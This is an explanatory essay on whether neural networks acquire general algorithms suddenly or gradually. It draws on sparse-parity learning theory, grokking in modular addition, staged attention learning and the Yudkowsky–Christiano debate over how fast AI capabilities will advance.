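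Amani and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained language model, on 1,024 worked examples. Ordinary training taught the model only the format. Standard reinforcement learning then left the reward at 0.1, the amount given for a correctly formatted answer. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations. An earlier method, which also revealed partial solutions but without adapting to the model's performance, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

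AdaBack again takes the steps from worked solutions, but gradually withdraws them. It also improved results on school and competition mathematics for models that had not yet been instruction-tuned. Neither AdaBack nor standard reinforcement learning helped instruction-tuned models or models whose pretraining had already covered most types of problem.

### A learner that already knows a method

In the last case, the training examples contain no intermediate steps, and the learner starts with a method. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 100 labeled inputs and asked for a short Python function that fits them. They collected up to five programs, tested each on another 100 examples, and kept the best. The model's weights did not change.

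For a parity of 10 bits out of 100, the chosen program was correct on all 10,000 test inputs. The same procedure recovered a three-bit parity, the parity of all 100 bits, and a test for prime numbers with 100 digits.

For comparison, the researchers used SGD to train a 75-million-weight Transformer from random weights. Given 100,000 examples of the ten-bit parity, it reached 99.8% accuracy on the training examples and 50.7% on new ones. Kou and colleagues' sign SGD would need about nᵏ⁻¹ = 10¹⁸ examples for this problem, so 100,000 is very few for a method that learns from averages.

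GPT-5's success does not contradict the lower bound, because the model did not learn the parity from averages. In the reasoning trace that Singhal and colleagues published for this task, it treated the examples as linear equations and solved them for the relevant bits by Gaussian elimination, which is not a statistical query method. A hundred random equations in 100 unknowns nearly always leave at most four solutions, and the other 100 examples are easily enough to identify the correct one.

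The bound also doesn't apply to how GPT-5 learned elimination. Textbooks explain the method step by step, and learning it from them is a different problem from discovering ten hidden bits from labels. A learner that knows the method can use it on any parity, so earlier training can replace a very long search with a short calculation.

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of writing programs. Pretrained models with 1 to 2 billion weights stayed at chance on the ten-bit parity after further training on 200 examples, and so did models with at least 30 billion weights that were given the examples in their prompt. But all these models were much weaker than GPT-5, and the prompt restricted the larger ones to outputting only a label, so they could not write out a calculation.

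Prior knowledge also helps less when the examples give no hint of which method to use. In another task, the label was the parity of the output of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. A few lines of Python can compute this label using a standard library, yet GPT-5's proposed programs were right only 50.1% of the time. The labels look random to anyone who has not guessed the exact rule, so a wrong guess gives no clue about what to try next.

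## Does a compact general algorithm have to be acquired suddenly?

Gaussian elimination, which GPT-5 used to find a ten-bit parity, is a short method that works on every parity. General reasoning may rest on a compact method too, though nobody can yet write it down. The argument that a learner must acquire such a method suddenly has four steps:

1. General reasoning rests on a compact algorithm.
2. The parts of that algorithm are useless without one another.
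3. A learner therefore gains nothing measurable until it has the whole algorithm.
4. So it acquires the algorithm suddenly.

Sparse parities are a clear example of a problem whose parts are useless alone. But they are not enough to show that a compact general algorithm has to be acquired suddenly, and the best-known writers who expect sudden gains in AI do not base their arguments on parts being useless alone.

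### What the advocates of sudden gains argue

*AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, argues largely from human evolution that intelligence has a simple core and that fast gains are likely. Natural selection shaped human brains for ancestral life, yet those brains were also capable of reaching the Moon, and people developed advanced technology too quickly for natural selection to keep up. Both points could hold even if a partial version of the human mind were useful.

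In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion of how fast AI will advance, Yudkowsky argues that a system with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later system need not have 95% of the later system's ability. In his sketch, chimpanzees have perception, concepts, memory and practised skills, and human intelligence adds reflection. Perception and memory are useful to a chimpanzee, so this account conflicts with the claim that the parts are useless alone. The account requires only that the last part multiply the value of the others.

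He also rejects a version of the argument in which understanding "clicks" and a system goes from understanding little to understanding nearly everything. He claims instead that a core of abilities trained on ancestral problems, such as chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, also works on problems as remote as building spaceships. He accepts that some underlying quantity always changes smoothly, but denies that its effects must also be smooth.

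Yudkowsky expects a threshold when AI systems begin to improve themselves, similar to the one in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 1.001 new neutrons on average, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, but if each produces 0.999, the number shrinks by about the same factor. With AI, the sudden change would come from feedback between one system and the next, even if the first system learned gradually, so experiments on parities do not test it.

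In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work well far outside their training conditions. He compares good capabilities to a well that systems slide into, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking. He adds that a system does not have to slide far to do impressive things, since humans greatly outperform chimpanzees without reasoning perfectly. Learning a parity is close to the opposite, because nothing pulls the learner's predictions towards a partial solution.

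Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, who tried to state Soares's prediction more precisely, treat a discrete jump as an optional part of it. One cause they suggest is a bottleneck, in which many skills improve steadily but one weak skill limits their combined use. Suppose a task requires ten skills to work at once, nine of which work 99% of the time and the tenth 10% of the time. The system succeeds on 9% of attempts, and raising the tenth skill to 99% raises success to 90%. Separate tests of each skill would have shown the other nine improving, so a bottleneck can cause sudden gains even when progress is measurable.

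### Replies about evolution

The dispute predates modern neural networks. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who expected the AI revolution to be as gradual as the Industrial Revolution.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that transforms the economy. He thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans is weak evidence about AI, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for economically useful abilities. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so if a general ability helps, they should find weak versions of it early.

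In staircase terms, Christiano expects AI training to include the lower-degree terms that evolution's target lacked, so learning would take several small leaps instead of one large one. If he is right, the human case is better evidence of what evolution rewarded than of how intelligence has to be built.

The forum discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* gives two possible explanations for why other species lack the beginnings of culture. One is that evolution happened to miss them. The other, which is the only one that resembles a leap, is that a little culture is of little use to an animal far below human level in other respects.

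Quintin Pope objects to the analogy itself in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). An animal learns much during its life, but most of that knowledge is lost when it dies. Humans began to use culture to pass on much more of what they learned, and Pope attributes their rapid rise to this change. A network's weights already preserve what it learns during training, so he sees no similar barrier left to remove.

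Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that a difference between evolution and AI development is not evidence that AI development will be smooth. Humans exist, so a small change to an ape brain can have very wide effects, whatever evolution was selecting for. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it leaves open whether AI training methods will reach such a change before or after they produce many weaker but useful systems.

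The answer matters for safety because gradual acquisition would let researchers study weaker systems first. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that the first critical attempt at aligning an AI has to succeed, but he expects people to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then.

### Useless parts make an algorithm expensive to find

If the parts of an algorithm really are useless alone, a learner has to find them together. Treat each part as one hidden bit among n candidates. By the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues, finding L parts at once then takes about nᴸ⁻¹ steps. The table shows the largest leap that a learner could afford, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

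| Candidates (n) | Largest leap in 10¹³ steps | Largest leap in 10¹⁶ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 3 |

When the parts of an algorithm are useless without one another, training for a thousand times as many steps lets the learner acquire at most two more of them. An algorithm with 20 such parts would take about 10³⁸ steps to learn, even with only 100 candidates to choose from. The learner would therefore never acquire a large algorithm of this kind, but the argument for suddenness requires that it does. If SGD has learned an algorithm with many parts, it probably found most of them through smaller leaps.

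The same reasoning applies to the human brain, because natural selection in Valiant's model is a CSQ learner and faces a similar limit. If the model is roughly right, evolution could not have assembled general intelligence from many parts that were each useless until all of them were present. The human example fits Yudkowsky's account, in which a small addition completes a set of already useful abilities, much better than it fits the four-step argument.

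Vaintrob says the problem with parities is that they lack incremental pathways. He suggests that a learnable algorithm has to consist of simpler pieces, each of which lowers the loss and can be found without relying on an exponentially unlikely event. A parity of three bits can count as one such piece, since SGD finds it in a reasonable time.

The condition that each piece must lower the loss is too strict if it applies to every component inside a network. In the two-layer squaring networks that Barak and colleagues trained, both layers develop together even though the first is useless by itself. A part can be learnable if it strengthens the gradient on another part, even before it improves any predictions.

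Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery call SGD's preference for learning in stages the low-hanging fruit prior. They compare two solutions to the same task. One consists of two circuits, each of which needs 10 correct parameters and lowers the loss on its own. The other is a single circuit that needs 15 correct parameters and doesn't lower the loss until all of them are right. The first solution is longer, with 20 parameters in total, but easier to find. If each parameter has two possible values, guessing the two small circuits one at a time takes up to 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 attempts, while guessing the single circuit takes up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

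These numbers only illustrate the idea, because SGD does not work by guessing. Vaintrob and Panickssery also trained a network on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a small pattern. Either the digit or the pattern was enough to determine the label, and they chose patterns about as complex to learn as the digits. The network learned to use both at similar rates. This supports the prediction that SGD collects several partial solutions, but it doesn't test whether SGD is more likely to learn a long decomposable solution than a shorter indivisible one.

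The low-hanging fruit prior, if right, also weakens the first step of the argument, because networks might reason by combining many shallow rules instead of using one compact algorithm. Vaintrob and Panickssery do not conclude that such networks must be weak, since repeated small additions could eventually build something deep.

Zach Furman takes a more favourable view of compact algorithms in a January 2026 essay. He argues that deep learning works because it in effect searches for simple programs built from reusable parts. His evidence includes image classifiers in which detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies feed into a car detector. Each of those parts is also useful for recognising other things.

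Searching all programs by brute force would take exponential time, so Furman needs to explain how SGD could find one in a feasible time. He tentatively suggests that simple programs lie on the paths to more complex ones, which would let training build a program incrementally. He presents this as speculation, but it gives a supporter of compact algorithms the same reason Vaintrob has to expect useful parts.

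### Small leaps with large effects

The argument about computing power rules out only large leaps. In the table above, a learner with enough computing power can make leaps of three to nine parts. It may go through a long plateau before each one. In the 100-bit experiment by Abbe and colleagues, the final leap of five bits took about 98% of the run. More computing power could therefore produce a sudden gain that smaller training runs gave no sign of.

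Even a leap of one can bring most of the benefit. Take the target

x₁ + x₁x₂ + 10x₁x₂x₃

The squares of the function's coefficients are 1, 1 and 100. Learning the first two terms removes 2/102 of the initial squared error, or about 2%, and learning the third removes the other 98%. The function is a staircase, so it belongs to the easiest class in the theory, but almost all the improvement comes from learning its last bit.

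This is a small version of Yudkowsky's point about 19 insights out of 20. Leap complexity does not measure how much the last part adds, and that part's effect on the world may differ from its effect on the training loss. So evidence that networks learn in small steps is not enough to predict that their usefulness will grow smoothly.

### How much progress is measurable

Parities support the inference that if an algorithm's parts are useless on their own, learning only some of them brings no visible progress, as long as progress is measured by accuracy. But the relevant weights can grow steadily while accuracy stays at chance, so the claim that a learner gains nothing measurable is too strong.

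However, an observer needs to know which weights to watch or which intermediate steps to test, and this may be impossible if nobody has worked out the algorithm.

It is also hard to say when a network has the whole algorithm. Furman points out that if one set of weights implements a program and another implements the same program with an extra subroutine, a continuous path connects them. The network's output changes continuously along that path, and even if training is fast, there is no obvious point where the subroutine appears.

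How sudden the learning looks depends on how often the model is tested. In the distillation experiment by Panigrahi and colleagues, the teacher's accuracy rose during about the last tenth of the steps it took to learn the parity. If a 100-day training run had the same proportions, the rise would take about ten days. Someone who tested the model daily would see the accuracy rising, while someone who compared only the starting and finished models would see a single jump.

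### Many skills at once

Sudden gains on separate tasks can add up to a smooth curve. Minniti and colleagues observed this with 64 parities of different frequencies, and a simple calculation can explain it.

Suppose a network has to learn many tasks, and the frequency of the i-th most common task is proportional to 1/i². The network learns each task suddenly, after seeing the same number of examples of that task. The second task is a quarter as common as the first, so the network needs four times as many examples in total to learn it. The tenth task takes 100 times as many as the first.

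| Total examples, relative to the first task | Tasks learned | Share of inputs from tasks not yet learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.0% |
| 1,600 | 40 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.6% |

Once the network has learned several tasks, quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves the remaining error. The 20th task makes up only 0.15% of inputs, so its sudden improvement barely changes the average.

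Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models improve smoothly with size and data because they learn separate pieces of knowledge and skill, starting with the ones they use most often. Networks trained on hundreds of sparse parities behaved as the proposal predicts. In language models, the loss on some predictions fell abruptly as models grew, while the loss on others fell gradually, perhaps because those predictions draw on several skills.

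Yunwei Ren, Eshaan Nichani and colleagues (2025) later proved a similar result in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Their target is a sum of many neurons of different strengths, with Gaussian inputs. SGD learns each neuron abruptly, but at such different times that the total error follows a smooth curve.

Both explanations depend on the tasks having separate parts. A general algorithm would be a part that many tasks share, and averaging does not hide a part that improves them all at once. Minniti and colleagues plotted a small example, a sharp drop in loss when their network learned a shared parity. If a hundred tasks all lacked the same final part, average performance could jump as sharply as performance on any one of them.

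A part that several tasks share can also be easier to find, because examples from all of those tasks provide information about it. That fits Soares's claim that many kinds of training teach the same lessons. A shared core could therefore be learned earlier than an equally difficult skill that only one task uses, and still have a more sudden effect on average performance across tasks.

### An algorithm with useful parts

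Modular addition is a better model of an algorithm than a parity is, because researchers know how a network computes it. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small Transformer on this task, with 113 as the divisor, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and much later its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%.

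By then the network had learned a method based on angles:

1. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies.

2. It combines the two inputs a and b with the rules of trigonometry, such as cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.

3. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and adds up the scores for all the frequencies. The cosine is 1 at every frequency when c is correct, and less than 1 when it is wrong.

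Nanda and colleagues found five main frequencies in their network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, adding them one at a time changes the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer as follows:

| Frequencies | Lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 0.67 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 0.76 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 |

Even one frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, though a little noise would put another answer first. Each additional frequency makes the answer more robust. The complete method is compact and works on all pairs, yet each frequency is useful on its own. Within a single frequency, however, the three steps depend on one another, much like the two layers of the squaring networks.

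Nanda and colleagues tracked the method during training by measuring how well the network did when they kept only the main frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies. By these measures, the method developed steadily well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came only at the end of this gradual change because the memorised answers interfered until weight decay removed them.

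Vaintrob and Panickssery trained a version of the same network and found that the frequencies formed one after another, but often in twos or threes at nearly the same time. They note that this complicates their own account, since a learner that collected independent parts one by one would rarely produce such clusters.

Nanda and colleagues could identify the main frequencies and trace the method back through training only because they had worked out the finished solution. The relevant bits of a parity can likewise be identified only once the solution is known. The tracing is strong evidence that this network acquired its algorithm gradually, but it does not let researchers predict when a network will acquire an unknown algorithm.

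### Attention patterns that arrive in stages

Transformers can also learn parts of a solution in order of usefulness, without anyone arranging the examples as a curriculum. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous 12. The 12 positions formed three groups of four, and each group influenced the next symbol by a different amount.

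The network had three attention heads, components that each select earlier positions to copy information from. An efficient solution assigns one head to each group, but at first all three heads focused on the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. While a head was moving, the others made up for its lost contribution.

To see what the network could do at each stage, Yüksel and colleagues compared it with Transformers that saw only the last 4, 8 or 12 symbols. The network's predictions closely matched those of the 4-symbol model first, then the 8-symbol model, and finally the 12-symbol model. The network therefore learned two working partial solutions before the full one.

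When all three groups had equal influence, the network learned one pattern first and the other two together. The separate stages thus depended on unequal influence. If several parts of a general algorithm were equally useful, a learner might acquire them at nearly the same time, so its learning curve might not be smooth even though each part would help on its own.

Learning also depended on the starting weights. When the attention weights of all the heads started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the network learned only the first pattern. Small random differences between the heads let it continue, but learning was slower when the differences were smaller. Symmetry similarly stops networks from learning some functions with the merged-staircase property.

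With less data, the network completed fewer stages. When Yüksel and colleagues used 600 training samples, it gave most weight to the first two groups and little to the third. A network can therefore learn a useful part of the solution without learning the rest. However, each group in this task adds its own contribution to the prediction, so the experiment does not show how a network acquires parts that depend closely on one another.

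### Differences between a parity and general reasoning

Most of the theory assumes uniformly random input bits, which give a partial solution no clues to use. Real data usually contain some clues. Bias in the input bits makes each relevant bit of a parity correlate with the label, and text often includes worked steps. Sparse parities are therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one, but nobody has measured how large the leaps in ordinary reasoning are, so we don't yet know how far from typical sparse parities are.

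The networks in the parity experiments also take inputs of a fixed length. A network that has learned the parity of 3 bits out of 50 has no weights for a 51st bit. The general algorithm for parity works for any length because it reads the bits one by one, remembers a single value, and reverses that value whenever a relevant bit is −1. A learner that sees inputs of many lengths might find this algorithm by solving short cases first, which isn't possible when the length is fixed.

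The largest difference from general reasoning is that each network learns one function. A trained network has found three particular bits, and that knowledge does not help if the experimenter chooses three others. Modular addition has the same limitation, since the network learns a single rule for a fixed set of pairs. General reasoning is supposed to work on problems the learner has not met. Its closest counterpart among the methods for parities is Gaussian elimination, which finds whichever bits are relevant.

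GPT-5 had already acquired that method when Singhal and colleagues tested the model. They did not follow it through training, so their experiment does not show whether GPT-5 acquired the method gradually or suddenly.
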